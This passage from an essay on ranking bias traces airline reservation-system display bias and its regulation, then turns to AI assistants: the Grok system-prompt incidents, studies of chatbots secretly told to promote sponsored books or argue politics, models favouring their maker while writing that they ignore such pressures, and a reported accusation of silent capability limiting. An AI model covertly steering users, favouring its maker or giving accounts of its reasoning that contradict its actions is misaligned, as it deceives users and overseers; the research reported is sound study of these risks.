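| Airline | Elapsed minutes | Penalty | Score | Place under North's rule | Place by elapsed time |
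|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (owner) | 265 | 0 | 265 | 1 | 3 |
| West (co-host) | 250 | 20 | 270 | 2 | 2 |
| South (competitor) | 230 | 45 | 275 | 3 | 1 |

North's rule exactly reverses the order by elapsed time. A passenger who takes the first flight on the list travels 35 minutes longer than necessary. If the list had thirty flights instead of three, South's flight might not appear on the first screen.

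### What the regulators knew

The Board had ordered the airlines to hand over internal documents. Records from American and from TWA, which owned a smaller system, indicated that a flight's chance of being sold fell with each line and each screen down the list. *Airline Reservations*, an encyclopedia article, reports that agents booked 90 per cent of flights from the first screen. That figure does not measure the effect of position, because a well-ordered first screen would show the flights most passengers want anyway.

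The owners' estimates are better evidence that they gained from their systems. American put its extra ticket revenue from Sabre at between $78.5 million and $150 million for 1980, and United put Apollo's at more than $160 million for 1983. United expected to earn 10 per cent more from an agency that switched from Sabre to Apollo. But display bias was only one source of this money, so the estimates are an upper limit on what bias earned. Agents also felt some loyalty to the airline that supplied their computer, which the industry called the "halo effect", and they trusted its seat information more because it came straight from the airline's records.

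The documents also contained evidence of intent. Studies that United commissioned found that agents tolerated bias and did not try to counteract it. The studies recommended that United make the bias stronger and subtler. In 1981 United began a project to vary the bias from route to route, which would make it harder to notice. American increased its bias several times in ways that agents were unlikely to detect.

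Passengers could be harmed even if their own agent found every flight. An airline spends almost as much to fly an empty plane as a full one, so losing a few bookings per flight can turn a profit into a loss. A reservation system's owner could threaten a competitor with such losses on every route at once. According to the Board, Air Florida apparently felt it had to promise United advance notice before entering any new market, and Jet America apparently assured United that it would not be a "low cost" airline.

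### What the Board required

In March 1984 the Board proposed letting owners choose their own ranking criteria, such as departure time or elapsed time, but barring them from considering which airline operated a flight. Owners would have to apply the criteria equally to all airlines and disclose the criteria and their weights to airlines and agents. They would also have to enter competitors' schedules and fares as carefully and promptly as their own.

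The Board issued its final rules in July, and they took effect in November. They prohibited owners from charging airlines different prices for a listing and from biasing displays, except against certain foreign airlines. United challenged the rules in court and lost. The Board soon closed as part of deregulation, and the Department of Transportation took over.

In its proposal, the Board had refused to say which order was best for passengers. American wanted direct and connecting flights in a single list, while others wanted separate lists sorted by departure time. The Board thought a compulsory format would stifle innovation.

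This still let owners favour themselves to some extent. Suppose the passenger in the example wants to leave at noon, and North's flight leaves at 12:05, West's at two and South's at three. If North sorts flights by how close they are to the requested time, it gets the same order as it did with its penalties, without considering which airline runs each flight. That order may even suit the passenger. But if North uses this criterion on every route, it will lose the top place where its flights leave at awkward times, and South can respond by changing its schedule.

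Connecting flights were a harder problem because there were too many possible combinations to search. Each system used a limited number of connecting airports for a route and built its list from those. An owner could choose the largest hubs, a seemingly neutral criterion, and leave out a competitor that was building a new hub in a smaller city. The Board asked for comments on whether to ban airport size as a criterion. It also asked whether passengers agreed enough about any criterion, such as arrival time or waiting time, to make it an industry standard.

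### How the owners responded

United and American complied with the ban on price discrimination by charging every airline the same fee, but they set it high. Before the rules, fees had ranged from $0.30 to $3.30 per flight booked, depending on the airline. According to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative agency, some airlines' fees rose by as much as 264 per cent on United's Apollo and 600 per cent on American's Sabre, while others' fell. Republic Airlines, which did not own a system, complained in court that the ban had raised its costs. Booking fees mattered because airlines averaged a profit of only about $2.50 per passenger on each flight even in 1978, their most profitable year up to then.

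Subtler bias remained possible through criteria that did not mention an airline's name, and regulators were still finding problems with such criteria thirteen years after the first rules. The Department of Justice reported complaints about how systems limited the listing of connecting flights and favoured connections on a single airline. This preference is easy to defend because many passengers prefer to stay with one airline, but it also helps large airlines with many connecting flights of their own, such as the systems' owners. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) required each system to offer at least one display without this preference. The Department of Transportation also considered a complaint that Apollo's operator had changed its display of single-plane flights to benefit its main owners, including United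 (Federal Register, 1997).

Airlines that owned reservation systems still had advantages unrelated to the order in which flights were listed. Agents could get more reliable seat information and print boarding passes for the owner's flights. In 1988 GAO again concluded that ownership gave some airlines an unfair advantage (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

### Did the rules work?

GAO wrote in 1986 that the rules had reduced the owners' extra ticket revenue, but it could not tell by how much. United argued that the rules had eliminated all of this revenue, while consultants for eleven competing airlines assumed that half of it remained. GAO found that both sides had arbitrarily adjusted data from before the rules. It recommended that the Department of Transportation study individual agents who used different systems.

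Such a study could also separate display bias from the halo effect by comparing United's share of bookings at Apollo agencies and Sabre agencies in the same city, before and after November 1984. Since agents' loyalty would probably not have changed overnight, a sudden narrowing of the gap would be good evidence that the old ranking had influenced bookings. If the gap stayed the same, either the ranking had mattered less than regulators thought or the owners had found ways around the rule.

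The rules probably ended the crudest practice, since an owner that had to disclose its ranking criteria could hardly list a penalty for competitors. It is much less clear how far the rules reduced the owners' overall advantage, and higher booking fees replaced some of the lost revenue.

### Repeal in the United States, revision in Europe

The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of the rules on 31 January 2004 and the ban on display bias six months later. The main reason was that American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, so the systems' owners no longer had flights to favour. Airlines were also selling more tickets through their own websites. They could offer the systems access to their discount web fares in return for lower booking fees, which gave them more bargaining power than in 1984.

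But a system that no airline owns can still sell a better position. The department acknowledged this risk. It kept the bias ban for the extra six months because it thought systems "might well be expected to bias their displays" if the ban ended at once. It expected that competition and its remaining power to act against unfair practices would be enough after that.

Twelve years later, the Department of Transportation adopted a milder rule in *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016). The rule covers flight-search websites as well as agents' systems. A system may give some airlines preference only if it discloses this in a notice at the top of the results. It must also show the flights that best match the user's criteria at least as prominently as any others. The eCFR's *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016) still listed the rule as current in July 2026.

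The European Union has kept its code of conduct for reservation systems. The current version, Regulation 80/2009, replaced one from 1989 and also covers rail journeys sold together with flights. The code prohibits systems from imposing unfair conditions on airlines or preventing them from using other systems, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2009/80*. In May 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the code with a wider law on booking journeys by air, rail, road and water, which would keep and update the code's provisions. BILL (2026), a legislative tracker, listed the proposal at first reading in June, so the code remained in force.

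### Why neutrality is harder to define for precedents

Two people with the same timetable will agree on how long a flight takes and usually on what it costs. They may disagree about which matters more, but each passenger can decide that when choosing a flight. Regulators could therefore define neutral ranking without deciding which flight was best. They prohibited ranking by the airline's identity and left the order to attributes that anyone could check.

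People don't agree in the same way on whether a precedent is relevant. When Mart's research assistants judged the results of legal searches, they agreed only moderately, although they had similar training and the same questions. Citation counts and dates are easy to measure, but ranking by citations favours established arguments and ranking by date favours recent ones. Opposing lawyers may each have good reason to call a different order fair. A medical database has a similar problem if doctors disagree about whether a large observational study should come before a small trial.

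Part of the 1984 rule would still work for research tools. A regulator could forbid a legal search engine from favouring a treatise because its owner publishes it, or a medical assistant from favouring a study because a drug company paid. That would cover commercial steering like Practice Fusion's, but not most of the editorial choices in West's digests or in a ranking by citations, because those choices don't depend on who owns or pays for a source.

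Such a rule would also be harder to check for an AI research assistant. A patent reproduced by USPTO.report describes a way to simulate a reservation system's screens from its display rules and count how often an airline's flights appear on the first line or first screen. An AI research assistant has no short list of criteria and weights to simulate. A tester could instead give it the same documents many times, changing only the publisher's name, and see whether the order changes. This would detect favouritism towards a publisher, but it would not show which order a lawyer or doctor ought to see.

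## System prompts: the Grok incidents and experiments on hidden instructions

The maker of an AI assistant can favour a source, a product or an opinion by adding one sentence to the system prompt, whereas an airline had to program penalties into its ranking to favour its own flights. Three incidents in 2025 involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that also replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. They are good evidence of how such instructions get added and how they become public. Nobody measured how the instructions affected Grok's users, so evidence on that has to come from experiments.

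### Three incidents at xAI

In February 2025 Wyatt Walls, an X user who posts about AI and law, published screenshots of Grok 3's instructions. According to VentureBeat, one line read "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In his post, which the Latin Times reproduces, the line appears in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. It was therefore an editorial choice about which sources to use, since Grok could find a critical article and leave it out of the answer.

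Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and chief engineer, confirmed that Grok had temporarily withheld such sources. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He took the episode as a sign that the system worked, because xAI let users read its prompts.

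He had a point about openness, because users found the line by reading the prompt, not by noticing a strange answer. An answer that omits three critical articles looks much like one from a search that missed them. But by his own account, a single employee had been able to change which sources Grok used for every user.

The next instruction became apparent within hours. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. In answers to unrelated questions, the bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white people there. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

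xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". The company named nobody and did not quote the instruction. Grok produced a version of it when users asked, but a language model can invent a prompt as easily as it can invent a court case, so the real wording remains unknown. Neowin reports that xAI already had a review process for prompt changes and that the person responsible had got around it. xAI promised stricter reviews and, according to IT-Online, began to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Soon afterwards Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same change was to blame.

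In early July xAI itself changed the published prompt. It added an instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes users' complaints about the result. xAI also instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X.

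xAI deleted posts and took out the line about politically incorrect claims. A few days later it apologised and gave a different cause. It said that a software update had brought back a set of outdated instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and that the bot had therefore echoed extremist users. If this is right, the prompt on GitHub was not everything the bot received, and people who blamed the published lines may have been looking in the wrong place.

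The February instruction is the closest of these to what could happen in a research tool. Users noticed the remarks about South Africa and Hitler at once, but a lawyer whose assistant ignores one publisher's commentary would see an ordinary answer. Grok's prompts were also unusually easy to read. Similar lines in products that hide their prompts would be less likely to become public, so the number of known cases is weak evidence of how common such instructions are.

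In June 2026, a Fortune headline reported a related accusation of "secret sabotage" against Anthropic, on the grounds that its model Claude Fable 5 silently limited its capabilities for AI researchers and developers. That dispute was about how much help a model gives certain users, not which sources it favours, and a company can impose such limits without changing the system prompt. But users face the same difficulty, because they can't easily tell a restricted answer from the model's best.

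### The same fact in two places

Companies often use system prompts to tell a model whom it is talking to, such as a student or a nurse. Neumann and colleagues tested whether it matters if this information comes from the company or the user. They used six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and 50 labels for groups of people, such as "socialist" or "Christian". Either the system prompt or the user told the model which group the user belonged to. The model then described all 50 groups to each kind of user, and software scored how negative each description was.

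For each group, the researchers took the gap between the most and the least negative description that any audience received. If $s_{ij}$ is the negativity of the description of group $j$ given to audience $i$, the gap is

$$B_j = \max_i s_{ij} - \min_i s_{ij}$$

A model that describes centrists the same way to everyone has a gap of zero. For five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the system prompt described the user than when the user gave the same information. The difference was greatest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and almost zero for GPT-4o mini. Claude wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand" when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, but described them as people who draw on ideas from both sides when the user gave that information.

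The models also ranked cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as one with four patients waiting for an organ. The user's identity had no bearing on who should come first. Yet when the system prompt told Gemini 1.5 Pro that the user was Black, it imitated Black American dialect in its answer and moved one patient ahead of another. In five of the six models, stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than stating it in the user's message did. The pattern was less consistent when the prompts only hinted at identity through tastes and habits, and the larger models' rankings moved further from the baseline when the hints came from the user.

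The comparison is flawed, though, because the two versions differed in wording as well as position. The user's version had only "I am" followed by the description, while the system version added an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction might well make a model write like a nationalist wherever it was placed. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of position, although the paper's title suggests it does. It is better evidence that one vague sentence about tailoring answers can change how a model describes third parties. A legal research company might write such a sentence with good intentions. If its prompt said that the user defends employers and wants answers tailored to that work, the assistant might describe the case law on dismissal less favourably to workers, and the lawyer would not know why.

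### A chatbot that promotes books

Neumann and colleagues studied only the models' output. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how people responded to such output. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

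The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the shop. Those in the chat versions talked to one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
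| Chat with a model told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. With top placement in the search engine, people picked one only slightly more often, and the difference is not statistically significant. This is consistent with the NBER's email, in which first place brought a paper about 30 per cent more readers, because a 30 per cent boost would have raised the figure only from 20 to 26 per cent, which is within the study's margin of error. Sponsored books gained about that much in the chat version with neutral descriptions.

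Telling the model to promote the books had a far larger effect. To get a rough idea of its size, suppose that the model steered a share $w$ of the participants with certainty and the rest chose at random. The share who picked a sponsored book is then $w + 0.2(1-w)$, which gives

$$w = \frac{0.612 - 0.2}{1 - 0.2} \approx 0.52$$

So the model would have decided the choice for about half the participants. Only 22 per cent reported any bias, so at least 30 per cent took a book because of the model without noticing. When the researchers told the model to hide its purpose, $w$ fell by roughly half, to about 0.26, and the share reporting bias fell to 15 per cent. The detection figures in the table are lower than these percentages because participants also had to say which books the model had favoured.

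The models promoted sponsored books partly by making the alternatives less appealing. They attached caveats to books without a sponsor or described them briefly and flatly, while sponsored books got 67 more words on average. Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these two tactics, though this is only a correlation because their use was left to the models. The models rarely invented information outright. An assistant could do the same with court decisions by summarising one line of cases fully and calling the other "fact-specific" in half a sentence.

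The labels helped little, even though participants had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not connect them to the model's arguments.

After choosing, participants could swap their book for one dollar. About as many kept the book in the promoted versions as in the others, and the researchers infer that the models had created real conviction. That inference seems too strong, because more than 60 per cent took the dollar in every version, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Most people apparently cared little about the book they had picked, and choices people care little about are easier to steer.

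### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether hidden instructions to a chatbot change its users' opinions. They built a general-purpose chatbot, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group kept the normal chatbot for eight weeks. Another did the same and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. For the third, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.

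The instruction described the model as a supporter or an opponent of the policy, whichever opposed the user's view, and told it to "gently guide the conversation" toward that position. The model could raise the policy only once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. For example, if a user asked about job losses from automation, the model might mention basic income and add an argument for it.

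Such openings were rare. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers showed everyone an economic news story and some suggested questions about money. Even then, the model raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it.

Opinions in the hidden-instruction group moved by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the model argued, about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The 95 per cent interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The one open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Expressed as votes on a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, these effects are 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

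People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction still rated it as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were all below 0.15 of a point on a five-point scale, and the group sent about as many messages as the others. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to push harder to have much effect, and would then risk losing users.

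### Why the results differ so much

A hidden instruction changed the choices of perhaps a quarter of the participants in the bookshop experiment, but it changed hardly anything in the political one. One obvious difference is that the bookshop instruction could apply in every conversation, since they were all about which book to choose, whereas the political instruction applied only when a user mentioned something related.

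We can estimate how much this matters from the political study's figures. People in the hidden-instruction group were 51 percentage points more likely to encounter at least one argument. If those arguments had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about $0.51 \times 0.36 = 0.18$ standard deviations. The actual effect was a fifth of that. Rarity therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and something else must explain the remaining factor of five.

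Part of the explanation is probably how much the model could write. Sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation with the hidden instruction, compared with 212 with the open one. The bookshop's models could argue throughout and also play down the alternatives.

Timing may matter too. Salvi and colleagues recorded the choice at the end of the conversation, while a voter might answer the final survey weeks after the last mention of basic income. The effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who, in the day before that survey, had a conversation where the subject could come up. It was smaller among those who had one at any time in the last week. People chose when to have these conversations, so the comparisons are only suggestive.

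There is little sign here that small effects add up over many conversations. Weekly surveys showed no growing effect. The third of users whose habits offered the most openings for arguments received more than twice as many as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. However, eight weeks is short compared with the years over which lawyers might absorb a way of thinking.

A choice is also easier to change than a belief. The book buyers had no prior view of most of the titles and probably found one thriller about as good as another. Voters began with a position, and the model argued against it. But their beliefs were not fixed, since the open conversation changed the views of similar voters a good deal. The researchers had picked basic income because few Americans have settled views on it. They expect hidden instructions to have even less effect on views about an issue such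 as abortion. That seems likely, though in their experiment the effect did not depend on how strongly people felt at the start.

A smaller test within the political study more closely resembles the use of a research assistant. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably, and for the others it gave a balanced account. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can evidently influence beliefs when users have come to ask about that subject, as lawyers and doctors do whenever they use a research tool.

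The participants in these experiments were readers choosing a free book and voters paid to talk to a chatbot, not professionals doing research. The effect on professionals is probably smaller. A lawyer, for example, knows more about her subject, can read the cases herself and has an opponent who looks for what she missed, whereas Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to look up the books elsewhere. But expertise gave economists little protection from the influence of the order of papers in the NBER's email, and Irish judges cited cases more often when Wikipedia covered them.

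The most plausible reading is that a hidden instruction could more easily influence which of several unfamiliar authorities a lawyer picks than change her view of a doctrine she knows well. The early links in the causal chain, from what people see to what they cite, would then be easier to affect than the later ones. The political study also did not manipulate the chatbot's choice of sources. Its researchers mention that biased sources might have more effect than a biased prompt, and in a research tool a prompt like Grok's in February could bias the sources directly.

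### A model with no system prompt

Removing the system prompt does not make a model neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a model's own preferences influenced its answer against the user's wishes, and they mostly tested models with no system prompt. They inferred these preferences from consistent patterns in what the model writes, which need not mean that it wants anything in the human sense.

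One of their tests resembles a small research task. A research engineer has interesting work at one company and an offer from another that pays more but sounds duller. His friends say research favours interesting work, and he asks the model only for relevant papers with two-sentence summaries. The researchers changed only the company names, which they drew from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

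The company names affected which papers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited. "Crafting a Job" by Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton argues that employees can reshape their own work, which makes a dull offer look better. The model cited it in 50 per cent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15 per cent when the engineer would be leaving Anthropic. It also summarised the paper differently. Another model rated each summary from 0 (stay) to 100 (leave), and the average was 60 when the offer came from Anthropic and 53 when the engineer would be leaving Anthropic.

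All the Claude models tested showed some bias of this kind, OpenAI's models showed none, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55 per cent of answers when Anthropic made the offer. The other models mentioned any possible bias in fewer than 1 per cent of answers. Even with that warning, the engineer could not have worked out which papers were missing without asking the question many times with the companies swapped and comparing the lists.

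The researchers also asked models to estimate odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend, in which an estimate above a certain threshold would send money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause. In half the trials, the causes were swapped. The threshold was the median of the model's estimates without a bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored the bet would send money to the good cause half the time. Those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time. By the formula used above for the bookshop, with 0.5 in place of 0.2, the bet determined about 80 per cent of their answers, compared with 16 per cent for GPT-5.6.

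Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet, even as they adjusted the estimate until it fell on the good side. Alibaba's Qwen models were more likely to write openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

These results can't be used to rank the companies. The researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models and kept tasks partly because they produced an effect there. A model may also pass a test because it has no relevant preference to keep out of its answers. The favouritism towards a model's own maker was mostly small, and the giraffe question is artificial. But the engineer's request is quite ordinary, and the model met it by choosing among real papers.

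Influence that comes from training can also be useful. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with six models that had not been instructed to persuade. About 44 per cent of those who discussed a proposal said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier "deliberative polls", where citizens read balanced material, question experts and talk to one another. This suggests the models were partly passing on good information. Unlike the polls, however, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The six models had very similar effects, so a user who compared two of them for bias might mistake their agreement for neutrality.

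### Changing the prompt and changing the model

The formula for an AI research assistant, $f_\theta(s, q, \mathcal{D})$, separates values that a developer writes into the system prompt, $s$, from values that training puts into $\theta$, the billions of numbers that make up the model. One employee could insert the February line into $s$, and xAI could delete it as soon as users complained. To remove a tendency from $\theta$, a company normally has to train the model further and then check whether the tendency is gone and whether anything else has changed.

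The two also leave different evidence. An investigator can read a system prompt, but nobody can point to a line instructing Claude to cite "Crafting a Job" when Anthropic is hiring. The bias exists only as a difference between large sets of answers, and Betley and colleagues stress that they can't say whether any single answer was biased. Intent is also much harder to infer from such a difference. Their best guess is that the bias comes from training Claude on Anthropic's written constitution, which discusses the company's mission and Claude's importance to its commercial success. But under the same constitution, Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping people. OpenAI's equivalent rules out treating company revenue as a goal in itself, which fits the absence of bias in OpenAI's models, but the companies' training differs in many other ways.

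Values that a model learns in training could also spread further through a profession than a hidden instruction in one product, because competing legal assistants can run on the same model.

A system prompt can also reduce a bias left by training. Betley and colleagues repeated the giraffe test on several Claude Opus models with the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for its consumer app. The prompt cut the bias by more than half in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Adding "Don't give a biased answer" to the question helped with Opus 4.6 but did little for 4.7. A long set of hidden instructions can therefore make a model more even-handed, so it would be wrong to treat every system prompt as contamination of a neutral source.

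However, the prompt did not consistently make the models more candid about the bias that remained. The researchers did not test it on the request for papers, so it is unknown whether it would have changed the citations.

Another of their tests suggests that it is more reliable to keep biasing information out of the model's view. They asked coding agents to pick the best of several answers in a file that also named the model behind each one. The same model had written all the answers, but the agents preferred those with more prestigious labels. Telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the preference in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. The developer of a legal assistant could likewise hide publishers' names while the model selects among commentaries, but she could not hide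 the names of courts, because a lawyer in Kentucky needs to know whether a ruling binds the judge.

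## Which papers language models choose to cite

If a developer hid publishers' names from an AI research assistant, the assistant could not favour a publisher but would still have to choose among the texts. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed eleven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic little more than the titles and abstracts of a set of scientific papers. The models still cited some papers far more than others, and mostly favoured the same ones.

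### Ten papers out of thirty

The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. The papers were published between 2015 and 2022 and had 50 to 500 citations each, which excluded obscure papers and classics. In each of 120 prompts, a model received 30 of these papers, drawn at random, and wrote a short review or position piece that could cite at most ten.

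A model might normally cite a paper because a search engine ranked it first or because its authors are famous. Here the random draw gave every paper the same chance of appearing. The researchers gave the models invented author surnames and randomly assigned years, but no journal names or citation counts. They also discarded the few citations that matched none of the 30 papers.

The baseline for each model was a simulated author who picks at random from the same 30 papers and cites as many as the model did. The limit of ten citations made a large difference. In a trial without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random ones.

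If papers were picked at random, the most-cited tenth would receive 15.6 per cent of the citations, rather than 10 per cent, because chance gives some papers more citations than others. When the models chose, the top tenth's share ranged from 23.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 30.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The papers that nobody cited are more striking. Each paper came up about 30 times, and a random author would cite it about one time in three. The chance that such an author would pass over it every time is

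$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{30} \approx 0.000005$$

or about five in a million. Some papers came up fewer than 30 times, which raises the average chance to about three in 100,000. Even so, the researchers would have had to run the whole experiment a few hundred times before a random author left out a single paper. The models left out between 2 and 20 of the 120. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cited a sixth of the collection.

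### The same favourites at three companies

The researchers calculated how much more or less often each model cited each paper than a random author would. These preferences correlated at 0.65 on average between models, or 0.71 after correcting for noise. Two models from the same company agreed only a little more (0.77 to 0.83) than two from different companies (0.63 to 0.70).

The models also agree on individual papers more often than chance would predict. If eleven models each cited a third of the papers independently, they would all cite a given paper about six times in a million and all omit it about 1 per cent of the time. In fact, they all cited it in 2.5 per cent of cases and all omitted it in 19 per cent.

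This weakens an obvious remedy, which is for researchers to use a variety of assistants. Like rival legal databases, models can offset one another only where their preferences differ. Suppose that the preferences of any two models correlate at $\rho$, that they are equally strong, and that $L$ models each write an equal share of a field's reviews. The fraction of one model's excess concentration (the part beyond random choice) that remains is then

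$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{L}$$

With $\rho = 0.7$ and eleven models, this comes to 0.73, close to the 0.72 that Alemohammad and colleagues measured. Even an unlimited number of similar models would leave 0.7. The researchers then searched for the best mixture and reduced the excess to 55 per cent, mostly by dropping the eight models that concentrated most. The best single model left 60 per cent.

A user could easily miss a preference like this because the reference list changes from one run to the next. When the researchers reran the same prompts on GPT-5 mini, the new lists shared only about 70% of their papers with the old ones. Across all the prompts, though, the model favoured almost exactly the same papers both times (a correlation of 0.97).

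### Methods before applications

The models tended to favour papers about the core method over papers that apply it. The researchers built an index that counts words such as "teacher" and "logit" as signs of core work and words such as "video" and "medical" as signs of an application. The index correlated with the models' shared preference at 0.54. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was among the papers the models favoured, and a paper on detecting objects in 3D was among those they avoided. The researchers devised the index after the experiment, so it is only a rough description.

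Whether methods deserve more attention than applications is a question about a field's values, and if reviews always favoured the same one, they could gradually change what researchers work on. But some of the preference for methods may be sound judgement, because the prompts were about "knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning", and it makes sense for a general review of that topic to explain the method before its use in 3D detection.

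Memory may also explain some of these preferences, since the models could have seen the papers and their citation records in training. To check, the researchers had models reword every title and abstract, and GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed. They also swapped the texts between records, and the preferences followed the text. So the models were responding to what a paper is about rather than recognising its wording. The invented surnames also had a small effect, about 5 per cent of the variation, which the researchers could not explain.

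A model could still have learned from thousands of reference lists what kind of work people cite. In a longer version of the experiment, eight models from OpenAI and Google wrote papers that were added to the collection for later rounds. The models' preferences correlated at 0.68 among the original papers but only 0.20 among the model-written ones, which fits that explanation. If models agree mainly about literature that existed when they were trained, they may spread their citations more widely across new research. Repeating the experiment with human-written papers published after the models' training ended would test this.

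### Eight experts, or mostly one

Any competent reader might prefer the same papers as the models, so the researchers gave 53 of the prompts to eight people who knew the field. Each paper appeared only about 13 times in these prompts, so even random choice would leave one or two papers out.

| Who chose | Citations to the top tenth | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18.7% | 1.6 on average |
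| Eight experts | 18.9% | 2 |
| Eleven models writing reviews | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |
| Eleven models only listing papers | 22.9–34.5% | 6–53 |

The experts only had to select papers, so the researchers also had the models only select papers, and the gap remained. The researchers estimate that any preference the experts shared was at most 7.5 per cent as strong as the average model's.

The comparison's weakness is that one person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so it is close to comparing eleven models with one reader. That reader faced 1,230 abstracts, many of them repeats. Someone who clicked on ten papers without reading much would have produced the same result as someone who considered each list afresh. The experts' choices on half of the prompts did not predict their choices on the other half, which fits either explanation. Combining people with different tastes also makes a group look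 more indifferent than its members are.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the models share a preference and much weaker evidence that experts don't. A better test would have thirty or more experts each respond to a few prompts and explain their choices.

### When the assistant has to find the papers first

Alemohammad and colleagues studied one topic and gave the models the papers, but an AI research assistant has to search for papers itself, and it misses many. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best deep research agent found 21 per cent of the papers that experts had cited in surveys of their fields, and newer agents reached only 25 per cent in a later test. However, *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) points out that human reference lists are a poor standard, because authors also cite papers for reasons unrelated to the topic, such as crediting software. Its search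 system, which follows citations from paper to paper, found about ten times as many relevant papers as a keyword search.

The order of search results can also change what an agent reads. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from systematic reviews, with about sixteen studies available for each question and four rounds of searching. In some runs they listed the studies that supported a conclusion first, and in others the studies that opposed it. This shifted the average stance of the evidence the agents read by about 0.24 on a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour).

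Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, asked a free assistant from the Allen Institute for AI ten questions about research evaluation, then repeated them a few days later. For the question on the effects of open-access publishing, only 13 of the first report's 38 references reappeared in the second, while for the one on schools of thought in evaluation, 21 of 22 did. In half of the queries, the report cited more papers than the search had marked as relevant, so some of the selection must happen while the model writes.

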